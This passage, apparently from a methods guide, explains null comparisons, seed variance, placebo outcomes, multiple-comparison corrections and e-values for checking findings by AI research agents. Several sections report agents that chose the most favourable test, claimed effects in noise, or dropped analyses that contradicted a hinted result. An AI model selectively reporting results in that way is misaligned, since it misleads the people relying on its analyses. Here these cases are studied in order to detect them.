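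Shuffling can also check a statistical method. *Measured or Real?* (2026) took real results from four benchmarks and randomly reassigned the models' scores within each question, so that any remaining differences between models were due to chance. The method found at least one false difference in 5% to 7% of the 200 shuffles per benchmark, close to the intended 5%.

A permutation test shows whether the judge's scores on these replies depend on which model wrote them, but not why. If the judge mistakes the baseline's opening compliments for sycophancy, shuffling the model names breaks up that pattern too, so the judge's error looks like a real difference in sycophancy. The test also can't separate the effect of the training recipe from the effect of the random seed.

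The outcome of this comparison depends on what the team shuffles. In finding (c), refusal rate and helpfulness correlate at −0.9 because the scorer gives refusals a zero. If the team shuffled the refusal rates among the eleven models, a correlation that strong would almost never appear, and the tautology would look like a solid result. Instead, the team should leave the refusals in place, pool the scores of all the answered prompts and reassign them at random. No model is then better at answering than another, but the correlation is still strongly negative, so the scoring rule alone can produce it.

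Passing a permutation test doesn't establish a cause. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) describes a property that differed between two systems (p = 0.0002) and predicted the outcome within one of them. It looked like the mechanism, but when the researchers pushed the system towards that property, the outcome only moved from 0.108 to 0.107.

### Baseline against baseline

To claim that C's training recipe reduced sycophancy, the team needs to know how much the rate varies when the recipe stays the same. Suppose the team retrains the baseline five times, changing only the random seed, and gets sycophancy rates of 30%, 24%, 33%, 27% and 36% on the same 200 prompts.

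The average is 30%, and the squared deviations from it add up to 90. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The difference between two single runs has a larger standard deviation, √2 × 4.7 ≈ 6.7 points, because both runs vary.

Variant C's nine-point drop is 1.3 of these standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The five baseline runs all used the same recipe, yet three of the ten pairs of runs differ by at least nine points.

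*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level. With five repeats, that difference is about 3.93 standard deviations, or 19 points here. The multiplier is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Comparing C with the average of the five baseline runs lowers the threshold to about 14 points, assuming C's runs vary as much as the baseline's.

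This leaves finding (a) unsupported but does not refute it. The true standard deviation could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 points, and at the lower end a nine-point drop would stand out. If it is about 4.7 points, six runs of each recipe would give the team a better than 80% chance of detecting a true nine-point drop. Adding prompts would help less than adding runs. A rate of 30% on 200 replies has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the standard deviation would still be roughly 3.5 points however many prompts the team used.

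Chanin applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a neural network's internal activity into many separate features. He scored the same autoencoder five times and found that the smallest reliable difference ranged from 0.004 to 0.086, depending on the metric. He then trained four similar variants with three seeds each. On several metrics, a different variant won with each seed. Calling variant H "the most honest" in finding (b) has the same problem.

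The kind of repeat needed depends on the claim. Rescoring one trained model doesn't show how much the result varies with the training seed, and even retraining with new seeds won't reveal a fault shared by every run, such as a biased judge.

### Placebo outcomes

A *placebo outcome* is something the treatment could not plausibly have changed. If the analysis finds an effect on it, something other than the treatment is probably producing effects. In an A/B test, for example, the team could compare the two groups of visitors in the week before the new page went live.

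For variant C, the team could add prompts that give no opportunity for flattery, such as requests to convert miles to kilometres. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the baseline's replies to these prompts as sycophantic and 1% of C's. The judge is then probably reacting to style, and the same error may explain much of the nine-point drop. Neither shuffling labels nor retraining the baseline would reveal this error.

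In *Auditing Discovery Claims*, a confounder (another factor that could explain the result) spoiled two successive designs of the same test. Both times, the researchers missed the problem until a negative control specified in advance exposed it. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for discovery agents, awards separate points for running a control with no signal and for checking confounders.

A placebo outcome only detects biases that affect both it and the real outcome, and finding no difference on the placebo may just mean that there were too few data. The treatment might also affect the placebo. If training against sycophancy changed a model's tone everywhere, for example, a difference on the unit conversions would be a real effect of the training rather than a sign of bias. Before seeing any results, the team should therefore choose the placebo and explain why the treatment cannot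 affect it.

### Untrained models

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks work internally, can run their methods on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

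The paper reproduces the problem in BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Some of the network's internal measurements correlated with whether film-review sentences were positive or negative. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove these correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The harder cases are effects that are clearly larger than chance would produce but no larger than those in a random network.

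*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models with their normal weights and with random ones. A Llama 3.1 model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the explanation predicted the text on which the feature was active. In many settings, random networks scored about as well as trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the input with noise. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

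Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, replied that this was a weakness of the scoring, not the autoencoders. A random network still yields features that respond to a single token, such as "file", and these are the easiest features to explain. One commenter quoted a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a small model with random weights, which also produced many single-token features. The researchers could not make sense of the other features.

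Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. Features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They also say they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used another method for finding features and found almost none in random networks. None of 175 features passed its threshold in random versions of a Qwen and a Gemma model, and 11 passed in a random Mistral.

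However, the reply does not settle whether the autoencoders work. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and instead fixed part of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The rest of each partly random autoencoder could still learn, which may explain some of its success. But scores this close give little reason to believe that the normal autoencoders found the right features.

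Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network. Repeating the training helps identify features that one run produced by accident. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but some features almost never did.

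### Hiding the real chart among charts of noise

Some findings are patterns in a chart, such as a cluster or a bend, with no obvious number to test. Statisticians can check these with a *lineup*, which *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) explains. The analyst simulates data without the pattern, charts them in exactly the same way as the real data, and places the real chart at random among the simulated ones. Someone who has not seen the real chart then picks the one that looks most different. If there are 19 simulated charts and the real data has no pattern either, the chance of picking the real chart is 1 in 20, or 5%.

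Using several observers makes the test stronger. If two out of five pick the real chart, the probability of at least two doing so by chance is about 2%. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) uses a similar calculation, adjusted because the charts in a lineup are not independent of one another. A language model could also act as an observer, but it would need a fresh session, because the session that drew the real chart already contains it.

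A successful lineup shows that the real chart differs from noise, but not necessarily in the way the report describes. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) points out that it can be hard to simulate noise that matches the real data in every other respect. If the real values are rounded and the simulated ones are not, an observer may pick the real chart for that reason. The paper also objects that a difference of exactly zero is often implausible from the start, so we may learn little from ruling it out. A lineup also doesn't show how many other charts the analyst drew and discarded.

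*Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) recommends a related exercise, the *Rorschach* protocol, for understanding the extent of randomness. It tests the observer rather than a chart. The observer looks only at charts of noise, to learn how much structure can seem to appear by chance alone.

### Giving the analyst data with no signal

A permutation test evaluates one result, but an AI agent also decides which comparisons to run, which to believe and how to word the conclusion. To test those decisions, the team has to give the same agent data with no signal and count how often it reports a finding, much as a Rorschach exercise tests an observer. The number-series experiment described earlier did this with five bare numbers.

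*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of whole analyses with a case where nothing is there. An agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex analysed 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and answered with a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes").

To create data with no signal, the researchers shuffled every column independently, which breaks every relationship in the table. They also made five changes that should not affect a competent analyst, on both the real and the shuffled data:

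- adding irrelevant columns
- replacing the column names with generic ones
- swapping the column names around while leaving the data and descriptions alone
- stating a strong belief that the answer is "yes"
- stating a strong belief that the answer is "no"

The agent ran 20 times with each change, for 100 runs on the real data and 100 on the shuffled data. Two checks then compared the scores.

The *Yes check* tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of the 100 scores, and the dataset passed if fewer than 5% of the resamples had an average of 50 or less.

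The *Overlap check* asks whether the agent answers differently when there is a signal. If f is the smoothed distribution of scores on the real data and g the one on the shuffled data, the overlap is

OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx,

which is the area that lies under both curves. It is 0 if the two sets of scores are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passed if the overlap was below 0.2.

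| Question | Average, shuffled data | Average, real data | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
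| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins monkey contests? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic people read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
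| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with age and culture? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported for six of the datasets. But in the five that failed both checks, the agent's average answer was already "no". The checks contradicted an average "yes" only once, for the schools dataset. They are more useful against a single unlucky run, since every dataset had at least one run that answered "yes".

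Even for the schools, the agent's average was 38 points higher on the real data than on the shuffled version, so the agent was responding to something in the data. The overlap probably comes from the real-data runs that ended in a "no". This suggests that the analysis is more likely to be unstable than unable to tell signal from noise.

The checks are also designed to catch only a false "yes". The original monkey study reported that the location of a contest mattered more than group size, but the agent usually answered "no". If the agent was wrong, neither check would reveal it.

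When the agent answered "yes" on shuffled data, it had often misread the statistics. In one run, it found p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 for the effect of children on affairs but still answered "yes", with a score of 80. In other cases, it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Another agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a higher score, but its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual frequencies, at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

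### Thresholds, runs and confounders

The verdicts for the two borderline datasets depend on the overlap threshold. If the researchers had set it at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the schools dataset would have passed both checks. If they had set it at 0.1, the mortgage dataset would have failed the Overlap check, since its exact overlap is 0.102.

The Yes check can also make trivial effects look important, because it tests whether the average is above 50, not by how much. If the scores vary as much as they did for the mortgages, an average of 51 would pass with about 700 runs.

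The study used 200 runs per question, or 2,200 in total. For eight of the datasets, 5 to 10 runs on the real data would nearly always have given the same verdict as all 100. The footballer dataset needed about 15 runs, the school dataset more than 50, and the mortgage dataset about 100. Even 100 may be too few for the mortgage dataset, because if the agent's true average is the observed 53.5, another 100 runs would pass the Yes check only about two times in three. Checks with fewer runs therefore work best where the answer is already clear.

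The larger problem is that shuffling every column makes the test easy to pass. Suppose richer school districts have both smaller classes and higher test scores, but class size has no effect on scores. An agent that ignores income would find a strong link between class size and scores in the real data and none in the shuffled data, because the shuffle also breaks the links with income. It could pass both checks and still wrongly credit small classes for the higher scores. To expose this mistake, the team would need simulated data in which income affects both class size and scores but class size has no effect of its own.

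Rewolinski and colleagues also tried a harder comparison, replacing the shuffled data with simulated data in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation in the outcome. For the footballer and mortgage datasets, the agent's average answer on the simulated data was "yes", so neither dataset passed any longer. The agent had apparently treated a very small effect as a meaningful one. This comparison is a useful test for trivial effects, but not for confounders.

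### False alarms in newer agents

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, November 2026) tested newer agents on a narrower task. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether it could build a forecast that would beat the historical average. In 110 of the datasets, no predictor had any effect.

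GPT-6.1 Sol claimed a winning forecast in 16% of these datasets, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34%, Qwen3-32B in 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional regression test that allowed for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8%. The agents broke no rule, because the instructions let them choose their own standard of evidence.

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the three commercial agents to claim success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. The table compares this with the original instructions, which Liu reran for the two GPT models. The weak signal is a predictor that explains 1% of the variation in returns.

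| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Weak signal detected, no rule | Weak signal detected, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Kamitani and Shirakawa's ratio for a positive verdict from Opus 5.5 was about 2 without the rule and about 16 with it, although the second figure rests on only three false positives. With the rule, Sol and Terra mostly just made fewer positive claims. The regression test detected 56% of the weak signals, and none of the three agents was clearly better than a version of the test that allowed as many false positives as that agent did. Liu suggests letting the agent search for a forecast and then applying a fixed rule outside the agent.

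These rates apply to one kind of forecasting problem, so a team should measure its own agent on its own kind of data. The team with the ten variants could make 20 copies of its results file, shuffle the models' codes within each prompt, and send each copy to a fresh session with the usual request. If the agent names a most honest model in 12 of the copies, its claim about variant H means little. If it makes no such claim in any of the 20 copies, its rate of false claims could still be as high as about 14%.

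To test whether the agent mistakes seed noise for the effect of a recipe, the team could give it the five baseline retrainings, labelled as five different recipes, and ask which one reduces sycophancy most. The shuffled copies would not test for this mistake.

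## Allowing for the number of comparisons and for selection

A null comparison requires rerunning the analysis. A reader who has only the results can still ask how many comparisons produced them, because more comparisons produce more false findings.

### Sixty comparisons

Suppose that none of the ten training recipes changed anything. Each comparison with the baseline would still have a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the team should expect 60 × 0.05 = 3 such results. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one would be

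1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Finding (a), the drop in sycophancy from 30% to 21%, is one of the 60 comparisons and has a p-value of about 0.039. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.009, 0.021 and 0.039, and the other 55 are above 0.05. With no correction, the team would report five findings, and (a) would be the weakest. If there were no real effects, 60 independent comparisons would still give five or more p-values below 0.05 about 18% of the time, so getting five would not be surprising.

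There are two common multiplicity corrections. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, so a p-value has to be no larger than 0.05/60, or about 0.00083. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure uses a limit that rises with rank:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with (i/60) × 0.05.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit.
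4. Keep that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00083 | 0.00083 | Both |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.00083 | 0.00167 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.00083 | 0.00250 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.00083 | 0.00333 | Neither |
| 5, finding (a) | 0.039 | 0.00083 | 0.00417 | Neither |

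Bonferroni limits the probability of reporting even one false finding to 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false, to an average of 5% over many analyses. That average doesn't make each of the two surviving findings 95% likely to be real, and the second only just met its threshold.

Bonferroni makes sense when the team will act directly on the result, for example by releasing a variant, and a single false finding would do damage. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening, when the team will retest whatever survives and would rather waste a retest than miss an effect. If the team had named C's sycophancy as its primary outcome before seeing any data, that one comparison would need no correction for the other 59.

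The 60 comparisons are not independent, because all ten variants share a baseline. If the baseline happened to give unusually many sycophantic replies, every variant would look better. The expected number of false findings is still three, but they tend to come in clusters. For the ten comparisons on one metric, the probability of at least one false finding is about 29% with a shared baseline, compared with 40% if each variant had its own.

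Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between tests, although it is stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some common forms of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli variant covers any dependence, but it divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/60, or about 4.7. Here it would keep none of the five findings.

The team can avoid some of this guesswork by shuffling the names of the eleven models within each prompt, keeping each reply's six scores together. After each shuffle, it recalculates all 60 p-values and records the smallest. The share of 1,000 shuffles in which the smallest p-value is 0.0004 or less estimates how often noise with the same overlaps would produce a result as strong as the best real one.

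### The best of ten

Finding (b) is that variant H is the most honest, at 78% against the baseline's 70%. The p-value for this single comparison is about 0.07, so the difference would not be significant even without a correction. But "the most honest" means that H scored highest of all the variants, so testing the claim requires a different calculation that accounts for selecting the top scorer.

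Suppose every variant has a true honesty rate of 70%. The standard error on 200 prompts is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant should score about 70 + 1.54 × 3.2 ≈ 75%. Luck alone would therefore give the best of ten identical variants more than half of H's lead. Any one variant has about a 0.7% chance of reaching 78%, and there is about a 7% chance that at least one of the ten does.

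That 7% still makes H look too good, because it treats the baseline's 70% as exact. The baseline also answered only 200 prompts, so its score may be low by chance. If all the samples are independent, the best of ten variants exactly as honest as the baseline would beat it by eight points or more about 21% of the time. The training seed adds more noise. If honesty varied between runs as much as sycophancy did in the five invented retrainings of the baseline, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the best of ten would score about 77% on average.

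Even if H really is better, eight points is probably too much. Choosing the highest estimate favours those that happened to err upwards, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. How much to discount the lead depends on how much the variants truly differ. Suppose their true rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, while sampling adds an error of 3.2 points. The best estimate of H's true lead is then

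8 × 2²/(2² + 3.2²) ≈ 2.2 points.

Reporting only significant results has the same effect. The baseline had 60 of 200 replies labelled sycophantic, so variant C needed 42 or fewer for a p-value below 0.05. It had exactly 42, a drop of nine percentage points, which is the smallest drop that could have been significant. If C's true improvement were five points, the experiment would detect it only about a fifth of the time, and the average drop among the significant results would be about 11 points.

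### Confirming the winner on new data

Held-out data remove the selection problem most directly. The team uses the first 200 prompts to choose H, then compares H with the baseline on new prompts. This is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The team should estimate the difference from the new prompts alone, because pooling them with the first 200 would bring back some of the selection bias.

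The new test has to be larger than the old one. For an 80% chance of detecting a true eight-point lead, the team needs about 470 prompts per model. For the same chance of detecting a true four-point lead, it needs about 2,000. Since eight points is an optimistic guess because of the winner's curse, the team should plan for the smaller lead. Splitting the existing 200 prompts in half would leave far too few.

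Testing H on new prompts checks only this trained copy, so a claim about its training recipe would still require retraining. If H fails, trying the runner-up on the same held-out prompts starts another search, as does submitting repeatedly to a noisy scorer. When an agent does the searching, the team should block its access to the held-out file until it has committed to a claim.

### Counting comparisons that the summary leaves out

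Correcting for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many were made, which summaries rarely state, so the first place to look is the code. A loop over ten variants and six metrics makes 60 comparisons, even if the text mentions only one. Filters and grouping commands reveal subgroup comparisons. A claim that H is the most honest model also compares H with the other models, and eleven models form 55 pairs on each metric. Finding (c), the correlation between refusals and helpfulness, is one of 15 possible correlations between pairs of the six metrics.

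The final script may omit what the agent tried and deleted, so the reader also needs the logs. The economist Scott Cunningham found that Claude Code saves a record of its reasoning and abandoned work, according to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' summaries of his newsletter. He gave 300 Claude agents data on the minimum wage and hinted to some of them what effect to expect. The logs showed agents dropping versions of the analysis that contradicted the hint, which readers of the finished paper could not have seen.

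Suppose the logs from the ten-variant experiment show that the agent also repeated all 60 comparisons within each of four topics. The total rises to 300, and the Bonferroni limit falls to 0.00017. Neither Bonferroni nor Benjamini-Hochberg then keeps any finding, unless the extra comparisons produced smaller p-values.

Sometimes nobody can recover the number of comparisons, because the agent may have worked in an earlier session that left no log, or someone may have trimmed the log. An agent can also look at a chart of all the results and test only the most striking one. The record then contains one test, but the agent chose it after making dozens of informal comparisons. It would have tested a different result if another had stood out, so counting only the tests that were run understates the number of comparisons.

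The reader can then calculate the largest number of comparisons at which a finding would remain significant. Under Bonferroni, this is 0.05 divided by the finding's p-value. For the strongest of the five findings, the limit is 125, which is a useful margin if the team is sure the agent made fewer comparisons. The limit for finding (a) is 1.3, so it is no longer significant if the agent made even one other comparison. If the plausible count is too uncertain even for this check, the team needs held-out data, or shuffled data that it puts through the agent's whole search.

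### Running every reasonable version

An analyst can also try many versions of a single comparison. For finding (a), the team might have two ways to handle replies that timed out, three reasonable prompts for the judge, two rules for partly sycophantic replies and two statistical methods. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. Correcting for 24 independent tests would be too strict, because most versions use nearly the same data.

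A *multiverse analysis* runs and reports all 24. A *specification curve* charts the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Readers can see whether the reported nine-point drop is typical or extreme, and which choice changes it. If the drop disappears whenever the judge ignores opening compliments, the disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy, so testing more prompts won't settle it.

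Reasonable versions of an analysis can differ by more than the usual error bar suggests. In another of Cunningham's experiments, 15 agents applied the same method to the same Brazilian data, using five software packages. Personal Learnings reports that they agreed on every structural choice but adjusted for different background variables. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.442, which is 2.4 times the average standard error the agents reported.

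Agents make a multiverse analysis quick to run but may summarise it badly. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman describes giving Claude Code the data from one of her papers, on how people label images when shown a model's uncertainty in different ways. She asked it to reproduce the results and vary the main analytic decisions. It worked much faster than she could have, but at first it looked only at overall effects, although her hypotheses concerned specific conditions. It then reported the share of versions of the analysis that gave statistically significant results.

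Hullman objects that this share has no clear meaning, because the versions are not random draws from anything. Suppose 18 of the 24 versions for finding (a), or 75%, are significant. Adding 24 near-copies of one significant version would raise the share to 42 of 48, or 88%, without any new evidence. It is more informative to report the range of estimates and what causes them to vary. To test the whole set, the team can shuffle the data many times, run all 24 versions on each shuffle, and check how often the median estimate is at least as large as the median from the real data.

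A multiverse is just another search if the agent runs the versions first and then decides which were reasonable. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres, proposes fixing the full set of versions before anyone sees a result and then auditing every run, according to a summary by dyb. Fishman and Sekeres estimate that agents make searching through versions about 172 times faster, based on one reproduction that took 14 minutes, against 40 hours for the fastest human team. In their model of journal editing, keeping false findings at the old rate would then require about 7,000 robustness checks per paper instead of 50.

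Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 to illustrate why counting checks no longer works. Their more useful result is that a stricter p-value threshold doesn't solve the problem by itself, because researchers respond by searching longer. The model relies on one timing comparison and a sample of economics papers, so the exact figures could easily change.

### Adding up evidence without fixing when to stop

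A team that keeps collecting prompts until p falls below 0.05 is also making several comparisons. Checking after each of five equal batches raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. *E-values* are designed for this kind of repeated checking.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 through reinvesting the payouts is at most 1 in 20. Reinvesting corresponds to multiplying the e-values, so the analyst can stop at any time and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the product has reached 20. For a false-positive rate of α, the threshold is 1/α.

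Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. One agent takes a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and proposes a narrower test that could undermine the null hypothesis. It sees the p-values of earlier tests and descriptions of the available datasets, but not the data themselves, so it can't pick a new test because it already knows how that test will come out. A second model rejects tests that aren't relevant enough. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value p, which the system converts with the formula

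e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1.

The figures in their ZAP70 example match κ = 0.5, which gives e = 1/(2√p). The first test found nothing (p = 1), so its e-value was 0.5. The second had p = 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but the reported totals imply an e-value of 0.5. The fourth had p = 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

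This flexibility means that a single test needs a much smaller p-value to count as strong evidence. The same formula converts a p-value of 0.05 to only 2.2, and a single test needs p = 0.000625 to reach 20. If the team retested C on two fresh sets of prompts and got p = 0.01 each time, the product would be 5 × 5 = 25. The team should leave out the original 0.039 because it picked that result after seeing it.

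Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets. They used a 10% level, which means a threshold of 10, and ran the agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the three benchmarks, DiscoveryBench draws on published research in six fields, and the other two concern genes that regulate immune signals. The table compares POPPER with a version that lacks the relevance check and with Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values that assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point.

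| False-positive rate at a 10% level | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER detected 58% to 64% of the effects that the researchers counted as real. Fisher's method detected 65% to 80%, but partly because it accepted effects as real too readily.

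The mathematical guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid and each test follows from the hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, POPPER's false-positive rate was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 tasks. Huang and colleagues attributed 36% of POPPER's failures to misread p-values and 17% to tests that did not follow from the hypothesis. Newer models may make fewer such errors. But shuffled columns are an easy test, because they can't show whether an agent mistakes a confounded association for a cause.

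POPPER also controls errors for one hypothesis at a time. A team that used e-values for all 60 comparisons would still need a correction, and Bonferroni would raise the threshold from 20 to 1,200.

### Searching across hundreds of papers

Cunningham also looked for signs of selection in agents' finished work. In March 2026, he had GPT-4o extract the methods and results of 651 economics papers produced by the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes the papers as fully automated, without human guidance. Cunningham examined the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. A t-statistic of about 2 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Unusually many results had a t-statistic of 2, and he concluded that the agents had been searching for significance.

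He withdrew the claim three days later. Personal Learnings recounts that a reader's question led him to realise that he had divided rounded estimates by rounded standard errors, which had created the pattern. An estimate printed as 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 gives exactly 2, although the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3. When he dropped the exact 2s, his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 would mean no excess.

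The correction removes the evidence of selection, but selection may still have occurred. The research-methods blog Data Colada explains that results bunch at the threshold only when analysts search "slowly", making changes that each move the p-value a little. If each new version of the analysis changes the p-value a lot, the reported result can be well below 0.05. In the blog's simulation, both kinds of search raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only the slow kind produced visible bunching. According to Personal Learnings, Cunningham later wrote that the Zurich agents describe their findings cautiously. That is reassuring about the wording, but checking what the agents discarded would require the logs.

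Selection can also happen across papers when each paper tests one hypothesis. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined papers based on NHANES, a large US health survey that software can download and analyse automatically. It found 341 papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in about the first nine months of 2024.

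Depression was the condition studied most often. Each of 28 papers reported a significant association between depression and a factor such as vitamin D, blood pressure or dental health, and none corrected for the tests in the other papers. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 associations as one family and applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, only 13 remained significant.

The result depends heavily on the choice of correction. Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept all 28, because its limit at the last rank is 0.05 and every published p-value was already below that. It would do the same for any list that contains only p-values below 0.05. The correction needs to count every association that researchers tested, including those they never published, and nobody knows that number. The latest survey alone has more than 700 variables, and Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that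 choosing the number of hypotheses "is not trivial".

Of the 28 papers, 12 reported p-values below 0.001. If there were no real associations, it would take about 560 tests to produce 28 results below 0.05, and on average fewer than one of those would be below 0.001. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for those 12 results, though confounding may still explain them. The 15 that failed the correction had p-values between 0.008 and 0.044, where chance findings are much more common.

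Some researchers also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one inflammation index, ten left out years that were available. Two of the papers linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had covered diabetes since 1999. The researchers may have had good reasons, but a reader can't tell whether they picked the years that gave the most favourable result.

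Repeating an analysis on the same survey doesn't confirm the finding, because the repeat draws on the same people and so has the same sampling error. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found that the number of NHANES papers repeating a factor and outcome from an earlier NHANES paper rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Suchak and colleagues suggest that a test on a second dataset may need no correction, for the same reason that a held-out test of variant H needs none.

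Neither study shows how many of the papers a language model wrote. The timing and the formulaic style suggest that AI tools helped, but cheap software and pressure to publish could have produced the same pattern.

### When most hypotheses are false

The share of false findings also depends on what fraction of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true, and tests each one with 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) at the 5% significance level.

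| | Hypotheses | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 50 × 80% = 40 |
| False | 950 | 950 × 5% ≈ 48 |

The agent reports 88 findings, and more than half of them are false, even though every test was valid and the agent reported every significant result. If half of the hypotheses had been true, the agent would have reported 400 true findings and 25 false ones, so only about 6% would have been false.

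Huang and colleagues point out that language models generate hypotheses that vary widely in plausibility, and too many of them for people to check by hand. A human team that can run only ten experiments usually tests its ten best ideas, but an agent that can run a thousand will also test much weaker ones. Making tests easier to run can therefore lower the share of findings that are true, even if the agent's statistics don't get any worse. An AI scientist system that also chooses which version to report based on its test results would lower that share further.

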